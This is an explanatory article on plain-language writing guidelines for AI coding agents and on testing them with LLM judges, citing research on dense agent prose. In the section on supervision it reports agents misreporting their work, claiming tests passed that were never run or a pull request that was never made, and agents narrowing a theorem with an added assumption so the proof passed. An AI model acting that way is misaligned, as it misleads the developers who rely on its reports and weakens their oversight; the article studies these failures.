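# Plain-language writing guidelines for AI agents, and how to test them with LLM judges and checklists

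## What are writing guidelines for AI agents, and what is an LLM judge?

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) running in software that lets it take many steps and use tools, such as a file editor, until it finishes a task. Agents write a lot of prose as they work, and people often give them writing guidelines, which are instructions in a file or setting meant to make that prose easier to read. One cheap way to test whether a guideline works is to have an LLM, called an LLM judge, score the agent's texts.

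When a developer asks an agent to fix a program that prints wrong dates, the agent posts progress messages about the file it is reading or the cause it suspects, then writes a summary when it stops. It may also save the change to the project's history with a short note called a commit message. It may open a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared code, with a description for the colleague who will review it. If the program now behaves differently, the documentation needs a new paragraph. Other agents write long research reports.

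These texts have different readers. The developer reads a progress message to decide whether to step in. The reviewer wants to know what changed and why. Someone reading the documentation a year later knows nothing about the conversation that produced it.

A writing guideline for an AI agent can be as short as a few examples. In a 2025 guide to writing instructions for its Claude models, Anthropic suggests showing the agent sample commit messages. In one sample, a rough note about wrong dates in reports becomes the title "correct date formatting in timezone conversion", with a line below it describing the fix. Anthropic reasons that examples convey the desired style and level of detail more clearly than a description does.

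### Where a guideline can live

A guideline has no effect unless it is in the model's context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* lists seven ways to instruct Claude Code, the company's coding agent. They differ in when the instruction enters the context, whether it persists after the software condenses a long session, and how much authority it carries. The most important places for style guidelines are the system prompt, the output style, the context file and the skill.

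The system prompt is the initial set of instructions, and it shapes how the model behaves throughout a conversation, according to Anthropic's *Modifying system prompts*. It usually comes from whoever builds the product.

An output style is a saved set of instructions on role, tone and format that Claude Code adds to the system prompt. Anthropic's *Output styles* recommends one for users who ask for the same voice or format every turn. Users choose whether to keep Claude Code's built-in software engineering instructions. Keeping them makes sense for someone who is still coding and only wants the agent to communicate differently.

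A context file is a project file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, whose text the agent receives in every session. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the software adds the content of CLAUDE.md to the conversation as project context, without changing the system prompt. AGENTS.md is an open format that grew out of work on several companies' coding agents. Each project decides what to put in it, and the format's website suggests including anything you would tell a new teammate, such as guidelines for commit messages and pull requests. A large project can have many AGENTS.md files. The agent follows the one nearest to the file it is working on, so a documentation folder can have its own style rules. OpenAI's main code repository had 88 AGENTS.md files at the time of the count given on the website.

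Guidelines can also go in a skill, a folder with an instruction file named SKILL.md that an agent loads when a task matches the skill's description. For example, the rule "state the result in the first sentence" applies to every reply one user gets if it is in an output style, and to the agents of everyone who works on the project if it is in a context file. In a skill, it applies only after the agent has loaded the skill.

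### How an agent loads a skill

Anthropic developed the format and released it as an open standard, which many other agent products have adopted. *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, Imani and Ahmed, 2026) uses a copy of one public marketplace that held 133,149 skills from 8,808 publishers.

A SKILL.md file opens with a short header that gives the skill's name and describes what it does and when to use it. Anthropic's 2025 guide limits the name to 64 characters and the description to 1,024. The body follows the header and contains the instructions, in any format. The skill's folder can also contain reference files, templates and small programs.

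An agent loads a skill in three stages, which the website of the Agent Skills standard calls discovery, activation and execution. For example, a writing skill's folder might hold SKILL.md, a word list and a file of rewritten examples. At startup, the software loads only the name and description of each skill the agent has. When a task matches the writing skill's description, the agent reads the whole body of SKILL.md into its context. It then follows the instructions, and opens the word list or the examples only if the task requires them. Anthropic's *Why use Skills* describes the name and description as the only part of a skill that is always present.

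This arrangement saves context because an agent with a hundred skills available needs to load little more than a hundred short descriptions. Once the agent opens a skill's body, that text takes up context needed for the conversation and everything else, so Anthropic advises authors to keep the body under 500 lines. It also advises them to link every reference file directly from SKILL.md. If one reference file points to another, the agent may preview only the first hundred lines or so of that second file and miss the rest.

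If a style guideline is stored in a skill, an agent may not open it every time the guideline applies. Anthropic's sample description for a commit-message skill tells the agent to use it when the user asks for help with a commit message or wants a review of changes that are ready to save. An agent that has just fixed the date bug and writes its commit message as a routine step has received no such request, so it may not open the skill. A context file is loaded in every session without a request, but its text takes up room even when the agent writes only one line to anyone. Experiments are needed to find out how often agents open the skills they have.

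### What "plain language" means

Most of these guidelines aim at plain language. *Plain language* (2023), the first part of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard ISO 24495, defines it as communication whose wording, structure and design are clear enough that its intended readers can easily find what they need, understand it and use it. ISO took the definition from the International Plain Language Federation, where experts agreed on it in 2014.

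Four principles follow from the definition: a document should be relevant, findable, understandable and usable. A document that follows the guidelines for the first three is likely to be usable, but ISO says the only way to make sure is to continually evaluate how well readers find, understand and use the information. ISO contrasts this evaluation with "mechanical measures such as readability formulas", which compute scores from surface features like word and sentence length.

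Plain language covers more than the short words people tend to associate with it. The International Plain Language Federation's *ISO plain language standard* reports that the standard contains roughly 485 separate ideas, of which only 7% concern word choice. Much of the rest is about structure, headings, design and knowing the audience. Gael Spivak, who chairs the Federation's committee on putting the standard into practice, pointed out in *The ISO plain language standard* (2023), a post on the Canadian government blog Our Languages, that it is not a style guide. It doesn't specify which words to use, so anyone who wants to turn it into instructions for an agent still has to write the rules.

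Government offices were working on plain language years before ISO. In the United States, the *Plain Writing Act of 2010* requires federal agencies to write plainly in documents that people need to get a benefit, file taxes or comply with a federal requirement. The Act defines plain writing as "clear, concise, well-organized" and suited to its subject and audience. It exempts regulations. It also rules out court review, so people cannot sue an agency over an incomprehensible letter.

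The detailed rules were in the Federal Plain Language Guidelines, which agencies consulted on plainlanguage.gov for more than twenty years. The government redirected that site in 2025 and the guidelines disappeared from it, but the Center for Plain Language has reposted the old text as *U.S. Federal Plain Language Guidelines*. A shorter official guide, *Principles of plain language*, remains online. Its first rule is to write for your audience rather than for the least able reader, so a text should be written for eighth-graders only if eighth-graders will read it.

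Under that rule, an agent can use terms from the code in a pull-request description for a colleague who knows the code, but the same terms in a summary for a sales manager would not meet the definition of plain language. When a document's audiences have conflicting needs, ISO gives priority to the primary audience.

### Strunk and Simplified Technical English

People who write agent guidelines also borrow from two older sources. One is *The Elements of Style* (1918), a short handbook for students by William Strunk, an English professor at Cornell University. Strunk wanted to give "the principal requirements of plain English style" briefly, and several of his rules are now well known, including "use the active voice", "put statements in positive form" and "omit needless words". He was less rigid than his reputation suggests, since he explained that omitting needless words doesn't require short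 sentences, only that every word should tell, and he called the passive voice "frequently convenient and sometimes necessary". His text is in the public domain, so anyone can paste it into a skill, and the *write concisely* skill on skills.sh lists his principles of composition nearly word for word.

Simplified Technical English, or ASD-STE100, was developed for aircraft maintenance manuals. In the late 1970s, manufacturers all wrote their manuals in English, but Boeing used American English, Hawker Siddeley used British English, and Fokker's writers were non-native speakers. European airlines, whose staff often read only basic English and sometimes needed translations, asked the industry for a common language. The first guide dates from 1986, according to *ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English*, the website of STEMG, the group that maintains the standard. The current edition, Issue 9,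 appeared in January 2025.

The standard consists of writing rules and a dictionary of about 900 approved words, to which writers add the technical terms of their own trade. According to STEMG's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an approved word generally has one meaning and one part of speech. "Fall" means to move down by the force of gravity, so writers cannot use it for a drop in pressure. The dictionary approves "start" but not "begin", "commence" or "initiate". If readers must know a condition before they do a step, the sentence gives the condition first and then the instruction.

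Strunk leaves the writer to decide which words are needless, while a controlled language makes many such decisions for the writer, and a program can check whether a word is on a list. But a controlled language suits a narrower range of writing. STEMG does not intend the standard for general-purpose writing, although it thinks short sentences, one topic per sentence and the active voice work well there too. An agent's installation instructions closely resemble a maintenance manual, but its report on conflicting evidence is much less like one. AminBlg limits *Simple English*, a skill that rewrites text by these rules, to technical facts and instructions.

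### LLM judges, criteria and checklists

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare texts. Its output depends heavily on what it is asked to decide. A criterion is one stated requirement that a text meets, fails, or meets to a stated degree, such as "The first sentence gives the outcome." "Well written" hardly counts as a criterion, because two judges can agree that a text is well written and mean different things by it. A checklist is a set of criteria that a judge scores one by one, with the scores combined into a total.

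Guidelines can also include checklists. Anthropic's 2025 guide gives a sample routine in which the agent drafts a text, compares it with a checklist, revises it, and continues only when every item passes. In this routine the agent checks its own draft during the task, whereas an LLM judge evaluates the finished text and can be a different model.

Suppose the agent that repaired the dates ends with this summary: "The wrong dates came from mixing local time and UTC. Reports now use UTC throughout, and all tests pass." (UTC is the world's reference time.) A judge can rate how clear the summary is to someone who has not seen the code, on a scale from 1 to 5, and here it gives a 4. It can also compare this summary with another, such as one that opens by describing the files the agent looked at, and pick the clearer one. Or it can answer yes or no to a single criterion, such as whether the summary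 states the cause of the fault, which this one does.

An LLM judge's score of 4 is hard to interpret unless the judge was also given a description of what earns a 3 or a 5. Asking the judge to choose the better of two texts avoids this problem, but the better text may still be bad. A checklist of yes-or-no questions shows an author what to fix, but the total score leaves out any quality missing from the list.

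Hong and colleagues applied yes-or-no checks to many SKILL.md files. They collected advice on writing such files from 29 online sources and restated each recommendation as a fault to look for, which gave them 26 faults. Simple programs could detect five of these, such as a file of more than 5,000 words. The other 21 required reading the file, so the researchers prompted a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, with a definition of each fault, an excerpt that showed it and a matching excerpt that did not. To check the model, two of the researchers first labelled 53 files by hand. Over 99% of the files in the study had at least one fault, partly because there were 26 ways to fail.

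Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the agent obeyed the guideline, whether a judge calls the text clear, and whether a reader understands it. A few lines of code can check some rules, such as a limit of 20 words per sentence, which the summary about the dates meets. A judge's verdict is a model's opinion of the text, and it is evidence about readers only to the extent that such opinions predict what readers do. ISO uses "evaluation" to mean checking whether readers understand, which requires a person who needs to find something out from the text. The summary could obey every rule and get a 5 from the judge, and a sales manager could still take "reports now use UTC throughout" to mean that customers in Tokyo will see their own local date.

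## Why is text written by AI agents often hard to read?

Recent AI models often use constructions that slow readers down, and they do so more often than human writers. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) measured this in text from 14 models. Users complain about other things too, mainly length and vocabulary. Agents' reports also leave out most of what the agents did.

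Nine of the 14 models were at or near the frontier in September 2026: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5 from Anthropic, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), and the open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small versions of Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3.

Twelve of the models chatted about everyday topics, such as whether to take up the guitar at 40. The nine large ones also worked as coding agents, finding and fixing bugs in five real projects. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the user in both settings. All 14 models wrote persuasive essays for assignments from American schools. Clark and colleagues analysed only the final message of each coding turn, the kind of summary a developer reads. They switched off skills and context files so that no project's style rules affected the wording.

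### The constructions

| Construction | Example from a model | Plainer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word sequence | "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | Every behavioural test fails on the original code |
| Verb made from a noun | "So yes - calendar it." | So yes, put it in your calendar |
| Inanimate subject with a verb meant for living things | "Puzzle patterns where this asymmetry bites" | Puzzle patterns where this asymmetry causes a problem |
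| Object relative clause without "that" | "behaviour the old code never reached" | Behaviour that the old code never reached |
| Stacked nouns | "Policy 1's class-time shutdown requirement" | Policy 1's rule that phones stay off in class |
| Long distance between related words | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords." | You learn no chords while the guitar sits in the corner |

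The plainer wordings are illustrations and do not come from the study. The originals are all correct English, and good writers sometimes use all these constructions, but it matters how often they appear.

Earlier experiments on reading suggest that each of them is hard to read. People read predictable words faster, and few readers will have seen "verified red" before (programmers call a failing test red). In "calendar it", the reader has to reinterpret a familiar noun as a verb. Readers also use whether something is alive to work out who is doing what, so they may have to reanalyse a sentence in which an asymmetry bites. They can group three or more nouns in a row in several ways, as in the newspaper headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim". In the guitar sentence, the reader has to remember the guitar for eight words before reaching its verb, "teaches".

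The constructions also tend to save words. "Bites" is shorter than "causes a problem", and leaving out "that" saves a word.

### Comparing the models with people

Clark and colleagues compared the models' chats with film and television subtitles, their coding sessions with posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and their essays with 2,934 highly rated student essays. All nine large models used more rare word sequences than the human writers, and more inanimate subjects with verbs meant for living things. In conversation, most of them also used more stacked nouns, more object relatives without "that", and longer distances between related words. The researchers adjusted for sentence length, so longer sentences alone don't explain the greater distances.

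These are rough matches. Scripted dialogue differs from typed chat, and the essay writers were in grades 6 to 12, so their age could explain some of the gap in the essays. The researchers didn't count noun-verbs or inanimate subjects in the subtitles and Stack Exchange posts, so the comparison with people for those two constructions depends on the essays, which are the least like an agent's report.

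A second comparison doesn't need a human text on the same subject. The researchers used the translation model NLLB-200 to translate each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which should keep the meaning but lose the original phrasing. If a construction becomes rarer after the round trip, the model that wrote the text could have said the same thing in a more ordinary way.

In all three settings, almost all the large models used rare word sequences more often than the paraphrases did. The same was mostly true of noun-verbs, inanimate subjects and object relatives without "that". But the models used fewer object relatives with "that" than the paraphrases did, which suggests that they tend to drop the optional word. In chat and coding, stacked nouns and long distances between related words also became rarer after translation.

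The essays changed less, and only two models showed a statistically significant difference in their use of stacked nouns there. Clark and colleagues suspect that long exchanges, unlike single prompts, encourage compression. If they are right, agents are especially prone to it because their sessions are long.

Translation software tends to use common wording, which flattens any text to some extent. But the same software changed the text of the small Llama models and the basic Olmo model very little, so flattening alone can't explain the results for the large models.

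### Which models are worse

Olmo is useful because its developers release the same model at several stages of training. The effects were small in the base model, which has only learned to continue text, and larger in the version trained to follow instructions. They were as large in Olmo Think, the version trained to reason, as in the far larger frontier models. So the style seems to come from later training rather than model size.

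The writing can also improve from one release to the next. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower (better) than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons across measures and settings. In eight of those 19, the gap was clearly larger than the uncertainty in the scores.

Clark and colleagues show that models overuse constructions that other experiments have linked to difficulty, but they tested no human readers. No one has yet measured how much longer developers take to understand a typical agent summary, or how often they misunderstand it. The study also covers only English, with ten chat topics and five coding projects.

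Older models had a related problem when summarizing scientific abstracts. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) asked five open-weight models for very short summaries of more than 35,000 abstracts, mostly from biology and medicine. They told the models the length of the summary that each paper's researchers had written. On the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the years of US schooling a reader needs, each model's summaries averaged between 18 and 24. The researchers' summaries averaged 15 and the original abstracts 16, so by this measure the models made the abstracts harder to read. Readability formulas are weak evidence of how well people understand a text, and long sentences explain part of this result. The worst of the five models, gpt-oss, averaged 38 words per sentence, compared with 22 for the researchers.

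### Can training explain it?

Clark and colleagues propose that models write densely because much of their recent training involved no human reader. Developers train models on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check, and this training rewards a correct answer whether or not a person could follow the text. The limited context window also encourages brevity. Training on human ratings probably isn't the cause, since earlier work found that such training rewards longer answers.

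To test part of this idea, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Many events had a shorter and a longer correct wording, such as "gave his wife a gift" and "gave a gift to his wife". They rewarded the model for correct sentences and, in some runs, subtracted a small penalty for every token (a word or piece of a word) it used. They never instructed it to write concisely.

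Without the length penalty, the model's preference varied between runs, with some always using the short form and others never using it. With any penalty, every run ended up using the short form almost always. In sentences like "knew that the answer was wrong", the models dropped "that" more than 98% of the time. People vary, and are more likely to keep "that" when the words after it are hard to predict. The trained models also dropped it after "sure" and "so", although their training had not covered those words.

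Those results come from runs in which the model was not penalised for drifting from its original habits. When the researchers added such a penalty, the preference for short forms grew more slowly. If λ is the penalty per token, Δ the number of tokens the short form saves, and β the strength of the drift penalty, the best strategy multiplies the original odds of choosing the short form by e^(λΔ/β). The researchers set β to 0.04. For a saving of one token, their smallest per-token penalty, 0.01, multiplies the odds by about 1.3, and their largest, 0.1, by about 12.

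The habit spread to only one of the four unrelated pairs of wordings that the researchers also tried. The model shifted from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof", but only when nothing held it back. So a length penalty can produce one part of the dense style. We can't tell from the experiment whether Claude or GPT-5.6 acquired their style this way, because the researchers couldn't observe those models' training.

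### What users complained about in 2026

Many developers who complained about agents' prose in 2026 named Claude Opus 5. The complaints come from people annoyed enough to post them, and nobody knows how typical they are, but they describe faults that counting grammatical constructions would miss.

The post *Pairing with AI #2* lists several problems with text written by AI agents: invented jargon, strange analogies, long convoluted sentences, and changing names for the same thing. If an agent's technical report mentions "the date check", then "the guard", then "the validator", the reader has to find out whether the program contains one thing or three. The post reports that these problems went away after a switch to an output style based on Simplified Technical English.

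On 20 August 2026, the newsletter The Daily Claude summarised several Reddit threads about Opus 5. One user had abandoned every project because of the model's writing, and the thread drew 172 comments. A developer with ten years' experience could barely parse Opus 5's sentences but did not have this trouble with Fable 5. The newsletter calls this evidence anecdotal. The measurements only partly support the users' complaints, because Clark and colleagues found that Fable 5, like Opus 5, overuses rare word sequences and inanimate subjects.

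Some of the jargon that users call invented comes from existing technical fields. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist who built a translator for the style that users have nicknamed "Claudish", gave "load-bearing" and "gated on" as examples in the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*. Claude is unusual in how often it uses such expressions, how it combines them, and how much it packs into a short statement. A model can draw on the vocabularies of many professions at once, and hardly any reader knows them all. Deng sees a practical benefit in learning the style, because someone used to it can understand the compressed output immediately. That may help a developer who reads agents' messages all day, but not a sales manager who gets one summary a month.

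Users also complain of length. *Focus is the Main Feature* calls Opus 5 "extremely chatty", with big words and a lot of them. This is compatible with the idea that models compress, because a text can be dense in each sentence and still have far too many sentences. In Normcore Tech's *Write for people* (2026), Vicki Boykis gives an example of padding from software projects. Any programmer understands "Bumped dependencies" to mean that someone updated the packages a program relies on. The inflated version begins "Performed a scheduled dependency refresh as part of ongoing maintenance practices" and continues for another sentence. Boykis can no longer get through the titles and descriptions of many pull requests.

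A pull-request description can be too long even if it is accurate and has no padding. Willison (2026), in *Hide your slop PR descriptions behind &lt;details&gt;&lt;summary&gt;*, finds that agents' descriptions are accurate and comprehensive, covering the problem, the solution and the checks the agent ran. He still reacts with "I'm not reading all of that", even when he directed the agent himself. The description takes longer to read than his instructions took to write, and nobody has decided which parts deserve a colleague's attention. He now opens with a short passage he wrote or chose himself and puts the agent's full text in a collapsed section below it.

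### Why it matters for supervision

An unread description of a small change wastes a little effort, but in a long project it can mean that nobody notices the agents have gone off course. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) had a team of agents write a theorem from quantum physics and its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The agents ran on several models, including Claude Opus and GPT-5 models, between February and June 2026. The code for the theorem grew to about 62,000 lines, too many for the physicists to inspect, so they supervised the work through a 150-page account in ordinary mathematical prose, called the blueprint.

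Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem is the one somebody wanted. At one point the agents added an assumption that made the proof easier and the theorem much narrower, and Lean accepted it. Other proofs came to depend on the assumption, so removing it meant reorganising a lot of earlier work. Only someone who reads and understands a theorem's statement can catch an error like that.

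By default, the agents often wrote too obscurely for a human to audit. They once produced about 2,000 lines of Lean and a whole blueprint chapter on two cases of no physical interest, a chain with no sites and matrices of size zero. Stating in the theorem that the number of sites and the matrix size are at least one made large parts of the proof unnecessary. The physicists then required self-contained prose, without names from the code or programmers' words like "wrapper" and "refactor", and had to keep correcting drafts that broke these rules. Lu and colleagues, who saw the project firsthand, blame the obscure writing for wasted work. But they did not repeat the project with clear prose, so we can only guess how much of the waste it would have prevented.

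Clear writing also doesn't help with facts the agent leaves out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final messages with the software's log of their actions in 5,851 sessions. Developers recorded these sessions while working in their own projects, mostly with Claude Code. A typical session had 59 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and a typical final message made four claims. On average, the message referred to 9.4% of the actions. The researchers also asked the model Claude Haiku 4.5 to work out from each message which types of action the agent had taken. It scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

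Most of these omissions are harmless. A developer doesn't want to hear about every file the agent opened, and a report that mentioned everything would be as long as the log. A better measure would be whether the reader learns the state of the task. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) takes this approach.

One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running a test. Another reported that it had created a pull request when it had only looked at a run of the project's automated checks and read some files. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found no support in the agents' logs for 63 of them. They chose the sample to cover different kinds of verdict from an automatic checker, so 63 out of 99 is not the rate at which agents make unsupported claims in general.

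They also found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log. A developer who read the plan may therefore find what they expected in the report. The researchers do not know why this happens and do not claim that the agents intend it.

No style rule would change "All tests pass", because it is already short, active and free of jargon. A content rule could require the agent to name the command that ran the tests, which would give the developer something to check. But each rule of this kind makes the agent's report longer, and Willison already has more than he wants to read, so guideline writers have to choose the few facts that the reader can't do without.

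### Readers who object to any AI prose

Some readers would object to LLM-written text whatever guidelines it followed. In *The revolt of the reader*, Cantrill (2026) argues that writing with an LLM breaks a social contract, because readers should not have to labour over a sentence that its writer did no work to create. They also can't tell which parts of the text are real. He cites a survey by Cynthia Dunlop in which 78% of 668 developers said they stop reading as soon as they detect an LLM, and 98% preferred an author's own imperfect writing to a version polished by an LLM. The respondents chose to take part and may not always act as they said, but resentment this widespread among them is hard to dismiss.

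Better style doesn't answer this complaint, because a guideline that makes text easier to read doesn't supply the work the writer skipped. From Cantrill's point of view, it could even make things worse. He compares LLM-written pieces to takeout that a host passes off as home cooking, and a guideline that removed the familiar signs of LLM writing would make the deception easier. He does accept LLMs as editors.

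Cantrill, however, is criticizing public writing under a person's name. When an agent reports on its own work, often no person could have written the report instead, because nobody else knows what happened. Cantrill suggests that people who generate an essay from a prompt should just publish the prompt, which makes sense if the prompt contains the ideas. But a developer who asks an agent to find and fix bugs learns nothing from rereading the request, and has to get the answer from the agent's report or the log. People will read the agent's prose in that situation, so it is worth making it as easy to understand as possible.

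Pull-request descriptions are a harder case because an agent writes them, but a person posts them and asks a colleague to spend time on them. A guideline can make the agent's draft shorter and clearer, but the colleague still can't tell whether anyone read it before sending it, so Willison chooses the opening lines himself.

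## What do plain-language guidelines tell an agent to do?

Published guidelines differ mainly in how much they leave the agent to decide. An agent told to "omit needless words" has to work out which words are needless, but it can apply a list of banned words without making that judgment. Other guidelines include examples of good writing or questions for the agent to ask about a draft, and many authors combine several of these methods.

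### Principles from a style book

obra's *Writing Clearly and Concisely* is a skill that gives agents Strunk's *The Elements of Style* in a short and a long form. The SKILL.md file lists 18 rules in a few words each, seven on grammar and punctuation and eleven on composition. A second file holds the book itself. It takes up about 12,000 tokens, so obra warns agents to open it only when they are writing or editing prose.

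An agent that is short of context can send its draft and the book to a subagent instead of reading the book itself. The subagent, a second agent with its own context window, returns a corrected version. But it hasn't seen the work the draft describes, so it can't easily tell whether cutting a word would remove a fact.

softaworks' *Writing Clearly and Concisely* has the same 18 rules but splits the book into four files of 1,000 to 4,500 tokens. For most tasks softaworks recommends only the file on composition, which is the largest. Six rules appear in bold: use the active voice, put statements in positive form, use concrete language, omit needless words, keep related words together, and end the sentence on the emphatic words. "Keep related words together" would catch the sentence about the guitar that "teaches you zero chords". The rule about forming possessives with 's is less useful, because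 current models rarely get that wrong.

A list of principles is short and applies to any text, but the agent has to know how to apply it. In Language Log's *Needless words* (2016), the linguist Geoffrey Pullum objects that Strunk's advice to omit needless words never defines "needless", and that writers who could spot a needless word wouldn't need the advice. Pullum thought "allowable" was clearly needless on an Oxford University form for claiming "allowable expenses", and bet that the university had no form for the other kind. But a reader replied that their own employer, which does government work, reimburses both kinds and uses "allowable" for costs it can pass on to the government. A beer with dinner is unallowable, but the company still pays for it. So only someone who knows the office can tell whether "allowable" is needless on its form.

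Clark and colleagues found that recent models already drop "that" and string nouns together, a problem Strunk's students probably didn't have. Both habits save words, so an agent told to omit needless words may cut small words that help the reader.

### Simplified Technical English

The skill by AminBlg takes far more decisions away from the agent. It paraphrases all 53 rules of the standard in about 20,000 characters, or roughly 5,000 tokens. The agent first decides whether each passage gives instructions or explains something, because the rules differ. These are some of them, with examples from the skill:

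- "One item, one name." A text that says "config" in one place shouldn't say "settings" in another.
- A noun phrase has at most three words. "The connection pool timeout configuration value" becomes "the timeout value for the connection pool".
- A condition comes before the command: "If the build fails, read the log."
- A sentence has at most 20 words in instructions and 25 in explanations.
- Writers don't drop words to make a sentence shorter. "Ensure file exists before running" becomes "Make sure that the file exists before you run the command."

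The first rule addresses agents' habit of switching between synonyms, which makes one action look like three. PostHog's *Writing simplified technical english* describes this fault. The last rule protects against the clipped style that "omit needless words" can encourage.

The skills disagree about when to apply the rules. PostHog tells agents to follow them while writing rather than produce a dense draft and clean it up afterwards. AminBlg adds a final check, in which the agent counts the words in its three longest sentences and searches for every "if" and "when" to see whether the condition comes first.

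The standard's dictionary is harder to put into a skill than its rules. Besides the approved words, it lists about 1,200 that writers must replace, according to ASD, the industry association that owns the standard. AminBlg leaves the dictionary out because ASD holds the copyright, although the standard is free to download. A model can't supply the dictionary from memory. *STE*, another skill, warns that words "you would swear are approved", such as "ensure", are not, and it relies on a checking program rather than the model's memory. Paperclip's much shorter *Simplified English* tells agents to use "approved words with one meaning each", but an agent without the dictionary can only guess which words are approved.

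Most authors therefore loosen the vocabulary and keep the sentence rules. AminBlg's default mode keeps technical words like "webhook" and "idempotent". *Pairing with AI #2* leaves out the full manual because it would be heavy and probably too limiting. According to 恶人笔记's *AI大神Karpathy最新洞察*, a Chinese commentary on a post by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, he recommends asking models for ASD-STE100 by name, or for 80% of it if the full standard is too strict. Karpathy finds that models know the standard well, which may be true of its general style even if they get the dictionary wrong.

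L1nefeed's *ASD-STE100 Claude Code Output Style* replaces the standard's dictionary with ten fixed verbs. Agents write "check" instead of "verify" or "confirm", and "start" instead of "launch". The file has fewer than 1,000 words, but because it is an output style, it is in context in every conversation. AminBlg's skill is several times longer but loads only when a task needs it.

L1nefeed's verb list includes "check", which STEMG approves only as a noun. L1nefeed also allows "I", which the standard doesn't approve, so that agents can report their own actions. These departures from the standard probably won't bother developers, who mainly need the agent to use the same word every time.

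A greater danger is changing the meaning of the text. STEMG maintains that Simplified Technical English doesn't do this if writers use it correctly, because it demands a high level of technical and language skill from them. Agents don't always use it correctly. In one of AminBlg's own examples, the original text advises readers with a failed database connection to check that the program can reach the database, since a firewall rule often blocks it. The simplified version reads "A firewall or security group usually blocks it." This sentence is short, active and easy to read, but it no longer applies only to failed connections. Read literally, it means that firewalls usually block the database.

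The rules on verbs can also remove doubt that the writer meant to express. AminBlg bans "may", "might" and "could" and replaces them with "can". Changing "a leak may damage the pump" to "a leak can damage the pump" loses little meaning. But when an agent has found a suspicious line of code, "this can be the cause" doesn't mean the same thing as "this may be the cause". To express that doubt under this rule, the agent would have to write something like "I think that this is the cause, but I did not test it", which is longer and more informative.

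Rules about words and sentences also don't cover the order of ideas. woosal1337's *asd-ste100* adds a second set of rules for order, because a text can pass every automatic check and still fail the reader if "the answer sat in paragraph four". L1nefeed asks for the result in the first sentence.

*Pairing with AI #2* later added a rule to put the main clause of a sentence first. Its example splits a sentence that begins "The behavior I deleted the comment about still holds". The new version begins "The behavior still holds, and the spec keeps it honest" and moves the deleted comment to a second sentence. The reader no longer has to hold "behavior" in mind through a clause about a comment. But the new version still has the other hard part of the original, "the spec keeps it honest", which pairs an inanimate subject with a verb meant for living things.

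### Banned words and patterns

A program can enforce a list of banned words with the same result every time. Automattic Design's *Design Writing* (2026) describes a skill for interface text, such as headings, buttons and error messages. The skill includes a program that checks for 47 banned words and 33 banned patterns. Problems that need judgement go to a person. An agent can run such a program without reading the list, so a long list need not take up much context.

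Signs of AI writing include patterns as well as single words. Automattic Design cites a Pew Research Center analysis of about 490,000 web pages, in which constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" have nearly tripled since 2023. Automattic Design also forbids concrete verbs with abstract subjects. Clark and colleagues give a similar example, an asymmetry that "bites". This rule is harder to check than a list of words because a program would need to know which nouns are abstract.

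A list of banned phrases can fail when the agent substitutes a similar phrase. If the list bans "delve into", the agent can write "dive into", so AminBlg's list of replacements has both. The *banned patterns* file bans starting a conclusion with "In conclusion", "To sum up" or "Ultimately", but an agent can still start one with "All in all". The entry's advice to just end is more useful, because it removes the need for any opening phrase.

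Lists of banned words also go out of date. Models overused "delve" in 2023, and the word faded in 2024. Newer models tend to use "emphasizing" and "showcasing", according to the Wikipedia editors whose notes Automattic Design used. A program that only matches text also flags banned words where they are the right choice, such as "robust", which many lists ban but which has an exact meaning in statistics.

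More importantly, these lists target words that make readers suspect AI, but those words, such as "in conclusion", are often easy to understand. The phrase "every behavioral test was verified red against the original" is much harder, but it would pass most lists because each word in it is ordinary.

### Examples instead of adjectives

Many style guides describe a voice with adjectives such as "friendly, confident and clear". These may change little, because an agent will usually rate its draft as clear already. Automattic Design therefore puts real pieces of text into a short file for each brand. Its team thinks instructions about persona and tone have about 5% of the effect people expect, and the examples provide the rest. That figure is an impression, not a measurement, but Anthropic gives similar advice about sample commit messages.

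Examples take more space than adjectives, so Automattic Design's skill has the agent load only the file for the brand it is working on. The skill also has the agent ask the designer about audience and voice before writing, unless a guide already covers them. The agent may not rephrase certain text. For example, it must keep "More than 99.99% uptime since 2005" exactly as written, because adding "guaranteed" could create a legal problem.

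If most of a guideline's effect comes from its examples, a bad example can do a lot of harm. L1nefeed gives agents a sensible rule: "If a rule and precision conflict, keep the precision." But the first example in the same file breaks that rule. It takes a message in which the agent has updated the configuration and adds that this "should hopefully resolve the issue", and changes it to "I updated the configuration. This corrects the error." The agent hasn't confirmed that the change worked, so the new version presents a hope as a fact. Agents already report tests they never ran, and an agent that imitates this example will sound more certain than it should. The example could have followed the same style rules and kept the uncertainty with "I updated the configuration. I did not test whether this corrects the error."

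An agent can also copy the wrong features of an example. If three sample error messages each have two sentences, the agent may write two sentences for every error message.

### Questions about the draft

None of these methods checks whether the document does its job. The blogger Anil Dash turned his years of advice on business documents into a skill with five tests, described in *Becoming Skilled at Making Documents* (Dash, 2026). The tests cover matters such as audience, structure, formatting and naming. The agent can apply them to a document it is writing or to one a person wrote.

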